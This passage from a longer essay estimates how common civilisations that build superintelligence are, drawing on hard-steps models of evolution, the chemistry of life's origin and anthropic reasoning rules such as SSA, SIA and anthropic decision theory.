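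Suppose a single hard step has a small chance r of happening in each billion years on a planet that stays habitable for T billion years. The chance that it has happened by time t is about rt, and the chance that it happens at all is about rT. Among the planets where it happens, the fraction where it has happened by time t is therefore about rt/rT = t/T, which does not depend on r.

With n steps that must happen in order, the chance that all of them have happened by time t is about

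r₁ × r₂ × … × r_n × t^n / n!

The formula divides by n! because n random dates can fall in n! orders, only one of which is right. Dividing by the same formula for the whole period T leaves (t/T)^n, and the rates cancel again. With three hard steps, only one successful planet in eight finishes in the first half of its habitable time. The gaps between steps and the time left at the end each average T/(n + 1), even if one step is far harder than another.

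Suppose each step toward intelligence takes 100 billion years on average on one kind of planet and 10^100 years on another. On the planets where intelligence did evolve, the inhabitants would find almost the same dates in their fossil records either way. The only difference would be how many planets produced intelligence, which the inhabitants could not observe from their own planet.

The formula gives an estimate of the number of hard steps. Carter assumed that the Earth would remain habitable for about another 5 billion years, which suggested one or two steps. Later climate models suggested that the brightening Sun would make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. If the Earth became habitable 4.4 billion years ago and has 0.9 billion years left, the formula gives about five steps. With 1.8 billion years left, as a more recent model suggests, it gives between two and three.

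### Estimating the rates from the dates

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and asked how many there were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues instead chose a fixed list of transitions and used their dates to estimate how long each would take on average. The transitions were the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), sexual reproduction, and human intelligence and language.

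They used a log-uniform prior for the average waiting time of each transition, ranging from 10^−14 billion years, about the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide, to 10^10 billion years. They then calculated how well each combination of waiting times fits the dates of the transitions on Earth, given that all of them had to happen while the planet was habitable for observers to exist. The table gives the probability that an Earth-like planet has a better than 1 in 100, 1 in 10^12 or 1 in 10^24 chance of producing intelligence in time.

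| Transitions in the model | Better than 1 in 100, before using the dates | Better than 1 in 100, after | Better than 1 in 10^12, after | Better than 1 in 10^24, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% | 68% |
| Life, eukaryotes and intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 6% | 30% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% | 11% |

The dates count strongly against fast transitions. If intelligence typically evolved within ten million years of the first eukaryotes, it would not have taken nearly two billion. The dates don't count against slow transitions in the same way, because once a waiting time is much longer than the Earth's habitable life, making it longer hardly changes the fit. The rate cancels, as in Carter's formula.

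The upper limit of the prior largely determines how rare intelligence looks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that, with three transitions, they would have to lower the limit on each average waiting time to about 40 billion years to get even a 10 per cent probability that a planet's chance of producing intelligent life is better than one in ten. They consider such a limit unreasonably strict.

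But their own limit is also arbitrary, and it excludes most of the low densities that matter for Bostrom's problem. If all four transitions took the maximum of 10^19 years, a planet's chance of producing intelligent life would be about 3 × 10^−39, and λ could not be much below 10^−19. A density of 10^−200 would need far longer waiting times than this prior allows.

The model predicts that planets around red dwarfs, small stars that can last a trillion years, should complete several hard steps between 10^4 and 10^10 times as often as the Earth because they have so much more time. If we are typical observers, it is odd that we orbit the Sun rather than a red dwarf. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that something must make red dwarf planets at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life. Climate models might confirm or refute this.

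### A timetable without hard steps

Mills and colleagues question Carter's assumption that the timescales of biological evolution and planetary change are unrelated. They review evidence from geology and evolutionary biology and propose instead that no step was hard. In their account, each step happened fairly soon after the Earth's surface became suitable for it, and humans came late because the conditions they needed came late.

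Oxygen is their main example. The air contained almost none until between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, when about half of the Earth's history had passed. Eukaryotic cells probably needed between 0.001 and 0.4 per cent of today's level to evolve. Humans need more than half of today's level, judging by the highest places where people live permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago. By these figures, the Earth was unsuitable for humans for the first 91 per cent of its history.

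Supporters of hard steps often point out that transitions such as the origin of eukaryotes seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer explanations other than improbability. Several lineages may have made the same transition, with all but one dying out and leaving no recognisable trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella*, for example, acquired photosynthetic bodies from bacteria around 100 million years ago, independently of the much older event that led to plants. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would have recognised them in the fossil record. The first lineage to succeed may also have left no habitat for later ones, or changed the environment so much that the transition could not happen again. Photosynthesis did this by filling the air with oxygen, which would probably destroy the chemicals from which life first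 formed.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative requires the environmental changes themselves to be likely, and they accept that if the rise of oxygen was a lucky event, it would be a geological hard step. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also tested a version of their model in which the last two transitions were impossible until oxygen levels rose. This made fast transitions more probable, but the probability that intelligence has less than a one in 10^12 chance of arising was still over 60 per cent.

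Because both accounts fit the dates, a reasonable prior has to include the possibility that intelligence usually follows once life exists and the possibility that it almost never does. Telescopes may eventually help us choose between the accounts, because if Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like planets.

### Life's early start

The Earth acquired oceans about 4.4 billion years ago, and life seems to have appeared soon after. This could mean that life starts easily. But if intelligence usually takes about 4 billion years to evolve from the first cells, only planets where life started early would have observers by now, so we would see an early start on Earth even if life rarely begins.

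Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, weighed the two explanations by comparing the hypothesis that life typically starts quickly on a planet like the early Earth with the hypothesis that it typically takes very long. He used a formula from his earlier paper, *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), which gives the minimum odds in favour of a quick start, however fast or slowly intelligence evolves. In the cases below, these odds are T/(2t), where T is the total time for which the Earth can support life (5.3 billion years) and t is the time from the first oceans to the earliest evidence of life.

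| Evidence | Age (billion years) | t (million years) | Minimum odds for a quick start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossils of microbial mats in Greenland | 3.7 | 700 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in an ancient zircon crystal | 4.1 | 300 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last common ancestor of all living things | 4.2 | 200 | 13 to 1 |

The odds follow roughly from the reasoning about hard steps. If life and intelligence are both hard, their dates are like two random points in 5.3 billion years, and the chance that the earlier point falls in the first 200 million years is about 8 per cent. If life starts quickly, an early date is practically certain, so it is about 13 times as probable as it would be if both steps were hard.

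Statisticians often call odds above 10 to 1 strong evidence. Kipping found that the odds stay above 10 to 1 however long the biosphere has left. They still reach 10 to 1 if an unknown civilisation lived on Earth 535 million years ago. If life began on Mars and travelled here, they are between about 9 to 1 and 10.5 to 1. He warns that the date of the common ancestor is a recent result that may not hold up, and that planets like the early Earth could be rare.

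Another weakness is that the formula treats the chance of life starting as constant over time. Totani notes that the early Earth may have been a better place for life to begin than today's Earth. If the right chemistry existed only for the first few hundred million years, life could only have started early, and its early start would not show that life starts easily.

Even if the odds of 13 to 1 are right, they only move probability from slow origins to fast ones. They would raise the probability of common life from 50 to about 93 per cent in the model by Sandberg and colleagues, which splits probability evenly between common and rare life. The remaining 7 per cent would still extend to extremely low rates, because the early date is no stronger evidence against a chance of one in 10^200 than against one in a million. Spiegel and Turner (2011) found in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological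 implications of life's early emergence on Earth* that the choice of prior dominates such calculations, and that early life is consistent with an arbitrarily low rate. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) likewise conclude in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that early life does not exclude the pessimistic possibilities. Finding life with a separate origin would be much stronger evidence than any date.

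### Whether life could be as rare as one origin per 10^200 volumes

A rate as low as 10^−200 can follow from ordinary chemistry. Many biologists think that life began with RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA that can store information and speed up reactions. Once a chain could copy other RNA, natural selection could improve it. Totani calculated how often such a chain would form if its units joined only by chance.

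A long chain is improbable because its units have to join one after another before the supply runs out, and because they have to form a working sequence. In Totani's model, the chance of joining l units falls as 1/l!. With four kinds of unit, the chance of a particular sequence is 1 in 4^l, or about one in 10^24 for 40 units. Totani assumed that each suitable planet has 10^25 usable units and repeats the process every year for 500 million years. His results are converted in the table into origins of life per Hubble volume, and the row for 113 units comes from applying his formula to Bostrom's figure.

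| Shortest chain that can start life | Stars needed for one origin of life | Origins per Hubble volume |
|---|---|---|
| 21 units | 1 | 3 × 10^20 |
| 27 units | 10^11 | 3 × 10^9 |
| 32 units | 10^22 | 0.03 |
| 40 units | 10^39 | 3 × 10^−19 |
| 66 units | 10^100 | 3 × 10^−80 |
| 97 units | 10^178 | 3 × 10^−158 |
| 113 units | 3 × 10^220 | 10^−200 |
| 127 units | 10^256 | 3 × 10^−236 |

Life could plausibly require a chain of 113 units. The RNA molecules that chemists have made to copy other RNA are all more than 100 units long, although researchers hope to find working ones of 40 to 60. If life needed two identical chains, one as the copier and one as the template, two chains of about 57 units would be as improbable as one of 113. Experiments without enzymes have conclusively produced chains of only about ten units.

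The figure of 10^−200 is therefore physically credible if chance assembly was the only way to make the first chain, but that is doubtful. Totani says that more efficient reactions may exist and that his calculation cannot rule out life being common. If unfinished chains could survive from one year to the next and keep growing over five cycles, a 42-unit chain could be expected within the observable universe. The rate also depends on how many sequences would work. If half of the 113 positions could hold any of the four units, the rate would rise by a factor of about 10^34. An error of a factor of 10^10 in the amount of raw material would change the rate by only the same factor.

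In the table, the number of stars needed also rises from 1 to 10^22 as the required length increases from 21 to 32 units. Totani argues that it would be a strange coincidence if the required length were the one that gives a planet about one origin of life, so life should either start many times on each suitable planet or almost never start on any. He thinks the first possibility conflicts with the lack of evidence for several origins on Earth. That lack is only weak evidence against several origins, however, because life could have started ten or more times with only one lineage surviving, according to an estimate cited by Mills and colleagues.

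Life this rare would still exist somewhere if the universe is large enough. Totani estimates that if inflation lasted twice the minimum time needed to explain the observable universe, it would have produced about 10^100 stars. Inflation would have had to last about three and a half times the minimum for us to expect one origin of life at 113 units.

### From intelligence to superintelligence

The last factor, f_super, has the least evidence behind it. The only intelligent species we know of has not yet produced a superintelligence and may never do so, which leaves no past case to estimate from. The nearest equivalent in the Drake equation is the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. Sandberg and colleagues found no clear arguments for its range, so they used 0.01 to 1, where published guesses lie. That fraction also measures something different, since a species could broadcast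 radio signals for a million years without building a superintelligence.

Some intelligent species may never develop advanced technology. Mills and colleagues report that an open fire needs at least 88 per cent of today's oxygen level, whereas people can live permanently with less than 60 per cent. On a planet where the level stayed at 70 per cent, a species like ours could survive but would have no fire for smelting metal. Other species may destroy themselves before they build a superintelligence, or decide not to build one.

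Such failures would have to be almost universal to matter as much as the uncertainty about life's origin. If 99 per cent of intelligent species destroyed themselves, λ would fall by a factor of 100, which is tiny compared with a range of 200 orders of magnitude. To lower λ by a factor of 10^20, all but about one in 10^20 species would have to destroy themselves, despite their different bodies, histories and institutions. It is hard to see what could cause this unless superintelligence is physically impossible or far harder to build than it seems. A sensible prior might therefore give some probability to a universal obstacle and otherwise spread f_super over a few orders of magnitude. f_super could also exceed 1, since one species might build several superintelligences independently.

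### The lower limit and the probability that life is common

How far down the prior extends and how much probability it gives to life being common matter far more than the details of planets or civilisations. The table compares five priors. The first four have an upper limit of 10^20 superintelligences, or about one for every three stars.

| Prior on λ | Probability that λ is above 1 | Probability that λ is below 10^−200 |
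|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform from 10^−20 to 10^20 | 50% | 0 |
| Log-uniform from 10^−200 to 10^20 | 9% | 0 |
| Log-uniform from 10^−1000 to 10^20 | 2% | 78% |
| Half log-uniform from 1 to 10^20, half from 10^−1000 to 1 | 50% | 40% |
| Sandberg and colleagues, converted to λ | 63% | Less than 0.001% |

In the first three rows, extending the range downwards lowers the probability of every density above the old limit. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a proposal by Tegmark to treat the average distance between civilisations as log-uniform, with no obvious upper limit. Taken literally, this cannot be used to calculate probabilities, because a log-uniform distribution over an infinite range gives every finite part of it a probability of zero. Someone has to choose a limit, and we cannot get one from chemistry. In Totani's model, a minimum chain length of 300 units would put the density at about 10^−742,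 but nobody knows the true minimum.

Giving common life a fixed probability, as in the fourth row, means that the lower limit affects only how the remaining probability is spread. But there is no agreed way to choose that fixed probability either. If Kipping's odds are right, they would raise the 63 per cent in the last row to about 95 per cent. The self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers like us, would raise it further.

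Intelligence could be rare even if life is common. Sandberg and colleagues gave f_int a range of only three orders of magnitude, while the hard-steps model allows it to be extremely small. If f_int had the same log-normal uncertainty as the origin of life, the probability that λ is above 1 would be about 40 per cent before applying Kipping's odds and about 61 per cent after.

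## Deciding what our own existence shows

A prior on the density, λ, leaves out the fact that intelligent life arose on Earth. If intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in ten, this is no surprise. If it evolves on one in 10^100, it was extremely unlikely to evolve on this planet. But in a large enough universe it still evolves somewhere, and whoever evolves there will find themselves on a planet where it did. Is our existence evidence that intelligent life is common, or would we have seen the same thing either way?

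Philosophers call questions about what our own existence shows "anthropic". According to *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006), some people think our existence doesn't favor a theory on which life is common over one on which it is rare, as long as the second theory makes it very likely that at least one intelligent observer exists. Others think our existence favors common life so strongly that hardly any evidence from biology could outweigh it.

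### Three rules and one example

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets out three rules:

- The self-sampling assumption (SSA): take the ordinary probability of each world you could be in, and reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist there and belong to your reference class. The reference class is the set of observers you think you might have been, such as all humans or all intelligent beings.
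- The self-indication assumption (SIA): reason as if you were a random member of all the observers you might be, including those in worlds that may not be real.
- Anthropic decision theory (ADT): keep the ordinary probabilities, work out which other agents' decisions are linked to yours, and choose the act with the best expected result given those links.

Bostrom, who proposed the name SIA, uses it for a principle that has to be added to SSA, while Armstrong uses it for the two combined.

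Suppose the universe is finite and contains 10^30 Hubble volumes. Under the hypothesis Common, one civilisation at our stage arises per Hubble volume. Under Rare, one arises per trillion Hubble volumes. We think the two are equally likely before considering our own existence, and we ignore for now whether we would see the other civilisations. Under either hypothesis, one civilisation in a million has the same evidence as we do about its planet and its history.

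| | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations at our stage | 10^30 | 10^18 |
| Civilisations with our evidence | 10^24 | 10^12 |
| Share with our evidence | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Odds under SSA | 1 | 1 |
| Odds under SIA | 1 trillion | 1 |
| Odds under ADT | 1 | 1 |
| Relative stakes under ADT, if we add up everyone's gains | 1 trillion | 1 |

If the reference class is all civilisations at our stage, SSA leaves the odds even, because a random member is equally likely to see what we see on both hypotheses. This requires a universe large enough that some civilisation almost certainly exists on either hypothesis. If there were only 1,000 Hubble volumes, the chance that any civilisation exists would be one in a billion on Rare and almost 1 on Common, so SSA too would favour Common by a billion to one.

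SIA favours Common over Rare by a trillion to one, because Common implies a trillion times as many observers we might be. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured Rare by a billion to one, Common would still be a thousand times as probable as Rare.

ADT leaves the odds even but changes what we should do. Suppose every civilisation with our evidence can accept a gamble in which it gains one unit of welfare if Common is true and loses a thousand units if Rare is true. Because they all reason alike, they all accept or all refuse. If they accept, the total gain is 10^24 units under Common and the total loss is 10^15 units under Rare, so someone who cares about the total should accept. Someone who uses SIA would also accept, but because they are almost certain that Common is true.

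### Why SIA multiplies by the number of observers

Neal gives an everyday example that makes the SIA answer look natural. A researcher recruits you for an experiment with between 1 and 20 subjects, and you initially consider each number equally likely. You were more likely to be recruited if the researcher needed many people, so the probability of each number should be proportional to the number itself. That gives 20 subjects a probability of 9.5 per cent and one subject a probability of 0.5 per cent.

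SIA treats existing like being recruited from a pool of people. Defenders of SSA can object that recruits exist before they are chosen, whereas we did not, so we learn nothing from having been "chosen". Defenders of SIA can answer that an observer who doesn't know which world is real also doesn't know which of the possible observers they are, and has no reason to treat some of these possibilities differently from others.

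The procedure, as Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, describe it, is to assign the worlds ordinary probabilities, multiply each by the number of observers whose situation is indistinguishable from ours, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. For a hypothesis H, this means

P(H | our evidence) ∝ P(H) × N(H)

where N(H) is the number of observers with our evidence if H is true. The reference class drops out. If it has C members, D of whom have our evidence, Bostrom's version of SIA multiplies the prior by C and SSA multiplies it by D/C, which leaves D.

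This rule raises the probability of high values of f_life and f_int in the formula for λ, because higher values of either mean more civilisations like ours. It does not change the probabilities of different values of f_super, the average number of superintelligences per intelligent species, because hypotheses that differ only in what happens after our stage of history contain the same number of people in our situation. For example, SIA leaves the relative odds of two such hypotheses unchanged even if one species in ten builds a superintelligence under the first and one in a billion does under the second.

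SIA also reverses the pessimistic results from the hard-steps model. Carter considered only planets where intelligence had evolved, so the rates of the steps cancelled. The number of such planets depends on the rates, so the rates matter under SIA. In the three-transition model by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, the dates of the transitions on Earth left a 0.2 per cent probability that a planet's chance of producing intelligence is better than one in 100, and a 94 per cent probability that it is below one in 10^12. SIA multiplies the probability of each case by the chance of intelligence in that case, which makes the optimistic case at least 20 million times as probable as the pessimistic one.

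The lower limit of the prior on λ, which nobody knows how to choose, hardly matters either. Suppose a prior gives 50 per cent probability to densities above 1 and 40 per cent to densities below 10^−200, and the low densities are due to life being rare. SIA reduces that 40 per cent to less than 10^−200. The upper end of the prior then matters far more, and the main evidence about it is that we see no signs of aliens in the sky.

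SIA favours easier evolution only up to a point. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if intelligence evolved quickly and reliably, most civilisations would appear early in their planet's life, and fewer would take 4.5 billion years, as ours did. SIA might therefore favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence usually evolves but takes several billion years.

### Choosing an act without settling the probability

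Armstrong developed ADT using a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how probable is heads?

SSA gives heads a probability of one half, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up however the coin landed. SIA gives one third, because there are three awakenings she might be experiencing and only one follows heads. Repeating the experiment doesn't settle the matter, because the coin lands heads in half of the experiments but only a third of the awakenings follow heads. Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool here, and asks instead what Beauty should do.

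Suppose that at each awakening she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she pays x pounds and cares about the total gain, the plan of always buying is worth, on Sunday,

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

so she should buy at any price below 67 pence. If she regards her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people and cares about their average gain, the plan is worth

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x

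and she should pay at most 50 pence. The first price is what SIA would suggest and the second is what SSA would suggest, yet in both cases she used a probability of one half for heads. The difference comes entirely from what she values. Armstrong's main assumption is that an agent can commit its future selves to a plan, so that Beauty does on Monday what she would have wanted on Sunday.

A selfish Beauty acts in line with SIA if she identifies with one particular body, but in line with SSA if she identifies with whoever has her psychology in the world where only one such person exists. Armstrong takes this as a sign that selfishness is not a stable concept.

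ADT therefore matches SIA under total consequentialism, which says the best act is the one that produces the greatest sum of value. Someone who averages value over all civilisations would refuse the gamble between Common and Rare. Only one civilisation in a million can take it, so the average gain is a millionth of a unit if Common is true, while the average loss is a thousandth of a unit if Rare is true.

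How an agent treats linked decisions also matters. Causal decision theory considers only what an act causes, while evidential decision theory also considers what it indicates about the acts of others. Armstrong notes that an evidential decision theorist using SSA generally acts like a causal decision theorist using SIA. Using SIA and also multiplying the stakes by the number of copies would count the copies twice.

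For agents who are not identical, Armstrong uses a self-confirming linking, which is a restriction on their joint decisions that holds if both agents believe it. For example, if two similar agents both assume that they will choose alike, and this leads them to make the same choice, their assumption was correct. An ADT agent accepts such a link with any agent that would do the same.

Because such links can extend beyond exact copies, SIA and ADT sometimes disagree even for a total consequentialist. Suppose a universe has 1,000 planets that match the Earth in every detail we have observed, and a trillion other habitable planets. One theory is that civilisation arises on every planet that matches the Earth and nowhere else, and another is that it arises on half of all habitable planets. SIA favours the first theory by two to one, because it implies 1,000 civilisations with our evidence rather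 than 500. But if civilisations on the other planets reason as we do about a similar choice, ADT counts them too, so our choice would be linked to about 500 billion others under the second theory and only about 1,000 under the first.

A theory fitted so precisely to the Earth would have a low prior probability, so SIA would rarely lead anyone to believe it. But the case shows that anyone making an estimate under ADT has to decide how similar another agent must be to us before its decision is linked to ours. Armstrong leaves open how to handle links that are only probable.

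### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's best-known argument against SIA is a thought experiment that Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, calls the best test of such rules. In 2100, physicists have narrowed the theories of everything to two. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other that it contains a trillion trillion trillion. The evidence is balanced, and a simple experiment will show which theory is false. A philosopher who believes in SIA tells the physicists not to run it, because the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely.

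Bostrom finds this conclusion unacceptable. It is even harder to accept if the physicists run the experiment and the result favours the first theory. Neal notes that the chance of fraud, incompetence or a misleading result is surely greater than one in a trillion, so the philosopher would keep believing the second theory whatever the physicists found.

The same thing would happen with estimates of λ. Suppose chemists concluded that life can start only if an RNA chain of at least 113 units forms by chance. In Totani's model, that would put the density at about 10^−200. Someone who accepts SIA would think it far more likely that the chemists had made a mistake. Shulman and Bostrom give an example in which intelligence evolves either on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000. Even if the other evidence favoured one in 10^1000 by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should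 be willing to risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting against it.

Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, defends SIA as the better of the two assumptions and calls the presumptuous philosopher "a bullet that we should consider biting". One reason to consider it is that SSA also leads to extreme confidence in other cases.

A less drastic reply is that nobody should be certain of SIA. If we think SIA and SSA equally likely to be the right rule and average their answers, the probability of Common in the example is about 75 per cent instead of practically 100. If biological evidence then favoured Rare by a billion to one, the average would be about 50 per cent, because Common would still be nearly certain under SIA and Rare would be nearly certain under SSA. Averaging makes the estimator less presumptuous, although there is no agreed way to assign probabilities to rules of reasoning.

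ADT makes the philosopher's bets less odd. Armstrong explains that an altruistic philosopher who adds up everyone's gains should accept these bets, because vastly more philosophers win the same bet in the larger universe. A philosopher who cares only about his own winnings would bet at even odds. Neither has to claim special knowledge of physics.

Armstrong also points out that the number of observers matters only if it increases the number of people in the philosopher's position. If each universe contained exactly one presumptuous philosopher, he would have no reason to prefer the larger universe.

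### Theories about density and theories about size

Neal distinguishes between rival theories that imply universes of different sizes and those that imply different densities of observers in universes of the same size. He thinks no clear conclusion is possible about size, but that SIA gives the right answer about density. Estimating λ requires the answer about density.

He assumes that two rational people who share all their information should reach the same conclusions, so a rule that makes them disagree is suspect. Suppose that 1,000 regions of space each contain an imaginary companion, a watcher who would be there whether or not life arose. On one hypothesis, a civilisation arises in 10 of the regions, and on the other, in all 1,000. For simplicity, each civilisation has one member.

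A watcher who sees a civilisation arise should favour the second hypothesis by 100 to 1, since the event was certain under that hypothesis and had only a 1 in 100 chance under the other. The member of the civilisation then talks to the watcher, and they share everything they know. If the member uses SSA with only members of civilisations as her reference class, she stays at even odds, because every civilisation has a watcher under both hypotheses. If she uses SIA, she arrives at 100 to 1, like the watcher.

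SSA can pass the test if both observers use a reference class that includes watchers and members of civilisations. They then agree on odds of about 50 to 1. Neal accepts that the test cannot always decide between rules, since more than one may give consistent answers. A defender of SSA could add that the real universe has no known watchers whose number is independent of how often life arises. The test still makes it hard to claim that our existence is irrelevant simply because someone would have existed anyway, since a watcher in our region would have learned a great deal from seeing us appear.

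### Ćirković's other objections

Ćirković regards SIA as an ad hoc device for avoiding the doomsday argument's conclusion that humanity will probably die out sooner than we think. He stresses that if we reject SIA, the number of observers in a theory gives us no reason to prefer it, whether that number is large or small.

One of his objections is that SIA favours absurdly crowded worlds. If more observers always count in a theory's favour, a theory with 10^100 inhabitants per planetary system should beat one with a few billion, even though the available energy limits how many thinking beings a region can support. This objection works against Bostrom's loose wording, that we should favour hypotheses with many observers, but not against the rule as Shulman and Bostrom apply it, which counts only observers whose situation is indistinguishable from ours. We can see that our planet has billions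 of people, so the rule doesn't count the inhabitants of a planet with 10^100.

Another objection is that SIA could discourage research. Ćirković cites evidence from the 1990s that stars with planets have an unusual chemical composition, and worries that SIA would have led astronomers to neglect such findings, because it favours theories on which planets are common. Estimates of the fraction of stars with planets have since moved towards 1, as SIA would have suggested, but a single case shows little about the rule. The better reply is that SIA concerns how to weigh evidence and gives nobody a reason to stop collecting it.

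His objection about infinity is harder to answer. If we give any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us, SIA implies that we certainly live in it. This problem needs separate treatment.

### Reference classes and the case against SSA

SSA requires a reference class, and the choice of class can change the answer completely. Suppose we add a second kind of intelligent being to the example with Common and Rare, leaving life on planets unchanged. These beings live in gas clouds, and there are 10^40 groups of them on either hypothesis. If our reference class excludes them, the odds stay even. If it includes them, the share of the class with our evidence is about one in 10^16 on Common and one in 10^28 on Rare, so SSA favours Common by a trillion to one, as SIA does.

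Bostrom compares the choice of a reference class to the choice of a prior, which many people accept as partly subjective. Neal rejects the comparison because a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas a reference class has no connection to such beliefs and at most reflects an ethical judgement. Armstrong's work supports Neal's view. If Beauty cares about the average welfare of a population that includes many other people, the price she should pay for the coupon rises from 50 pence towards 67 pence as that population grows. The arbitrary choice of whom to count in SSA therefore corresponds to the choice of whose welfare to average.

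SSA can also lead to presumptuous conclusions. In a case Shulman and Bostrom discuss, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Before you know your room number, SSA gives even odds and SIA gives odds of 100 to 1 for tails. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, SIA gives even odds, while SSA gives 100 to 1 for heads, as long as your reference class includes the people in the other rooms. Both rules give extreme odds at one stage or the other, so extreme odds alone are no reason to choose SSA.

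The doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to history. About 60 billion humans lived before us. If there will be 100 billion humans in total, our place in the birth order is unremarkable, but if there will be 10^18, we are surprisingly early. SSA therefore favours the smaller total by a factor of ten million. SIA favours the larger total by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

In a stranger case, which Ćirković quotes from Bostrom, a future world government faces a series of possible gamma-ray bursts, each of which astronomers consider 90 per cent likely. The government resolves that if a burst happens, it will found enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live. If one burst would multiply that number by 1,000, the burst's probability under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, is less than 1 per cent, because a burst would make us improbably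 early among all humans. The resolution therefore seems to protect the Earth, even though it has no effect on the stars that would produce the bursts.

Ćirković defends SSA against the charge that this involves backward causation. He argues that influence from the future to the past is contradictory only if someone can use it to prevent its own cause, which nobody can do in this story. He adds that the probabilities describe our ignorance of whether the burst will happen, so they need not match the physical chances. These arguments show that SSA is consistent, but they don't make it more believable that a resolution about space colonies is good evidence about gamma-ray bursts.

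### Conditioning on everything we remember

Neal's own proposal, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), avoids both assumptions. It starts from the principle that we should use all our evidence, including every trivial memory. "Non-indexical" means that we leave out the information that these memories are ours and consider only that someone has them. We then compare how probable it is, on each hypothesis, that a person with exactly these memories exists.

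If each of N observers has a tiny chance ε of having your exact memories, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − ε)^N ≈ Nε

as long as Nε is much smaller than 1. A trillion times as many observers then makes the existence of someone like you a trillion times as probable, so FNC favours Common by a trillion to one. It gives the same answer as SIA without a reference class and without treating existence as a kind of selection.

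The approximation fails in a very large universe. Suppose your memories contain a billion bits, so that there are about 10^(300 million) possible sets of memories. A universe of 10^30 Hubble volumes has far too few observers for us to expect any of them to have yours. But in a universe so large that exact duplicates of our Hubble volume exist, someone has your memories whether life is common or rare. The probability that someone has them is then almost 1 in both cases, so the odds return to even.

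Neal restricts his argument to universes that are not large enough for this and deals with infinite ones separately. The restriction is a serious weakness in an estimate of λ. Odds of a trillion to one could become even just because space extends much further than we can see, although the extra space affects nothing we could ever observe.

### Why we don't belong to a vast civilisation

SSA also makes a prediction that appears to be false. Olum's *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* considers a civilisation that has settled a billion planets in its galaxy, with ten billion people on each. It has 10^19 members, a billion times as many as ours. If only a tenth of existing civilisations have grown this large, only about one person in a hundred million lives outside a large civilisation. Under SSA we should therefore expect to belong to a large one, but we do not. If some civilisations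 spread to other galaxies, or use most of the energy of their stars, we are even less typical.

Olum concludes that something must be wrong with either anthropic reasoning or our picture of the universe. He resists giving up anthropic reasoning altogether. For any experiment, some civilisation in an infinite universe will have obtained a misleading result by chance. Unless we can assume we are probably not in such a civilisation, no experiment could count against a theory.

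He considers several other ways out:

- We could regard ourselves as a random civilisation instead of a random individual. Olum compares this to an experiment with equal numbers of groups of 10 and groups of 1,000. A participant should still expect to be in a large group.
- Members of large civilisations may not wonder about this question, which would exclude them from the reference class. But civilisations that have discovered a particle also stop wondering about its mass, and excluding them would prevent us from learning anything from our own failure to find it.
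- Advanced civilisations may consist of a single mind, or of minds too different from ours to count. This would have to be true of nearly all of them.
- Almost no civilisations may grow large. Olum finds it hard to see why only one in a billion would succeed, but he thinks several obstacles together might explain it. If nine independent obstacles each stopped 90 per cent of civilisations, one in a billion would remain.

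For someone estimating λ, the last option lowers the chance that intelligent species ever spread widely, and it may also lower f_super. With all individuals as the reference class, SSA favours the hypothesis that practically no civilisations grow large over the hypothesis that a tenth do, by a factor of about a hundred million. SIA has almost no such effect as long as large civilisations don't prevent small ones from arising, because there are then about as many people in our situation under either hypothesis.

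Anyone who uses SSA to avoid the presumptuous philosopher problem therefore has to either accept a different strong conclusion about the future of civilisations or find a reason to exclude members of large civilisations from the reference class.

### What evolution on Earth can show under SSA

Even if our existence is no evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, other features of life on Earth may be. Shulman and Bostrom looked for such evidence because some philosophers and engineers had argued that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence, since blind evolution did. That argument fails if evolution produced intelligence on only one planet in 10^1000.

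Under SSA, every observer will find that the steps needed for their own existence happened, however improbable those steps were, but they are not guaranteed to find anything else. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which human evolution did not require. If we think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with observers like us, finding it on Earth favours the second possibility by 100 to 1.

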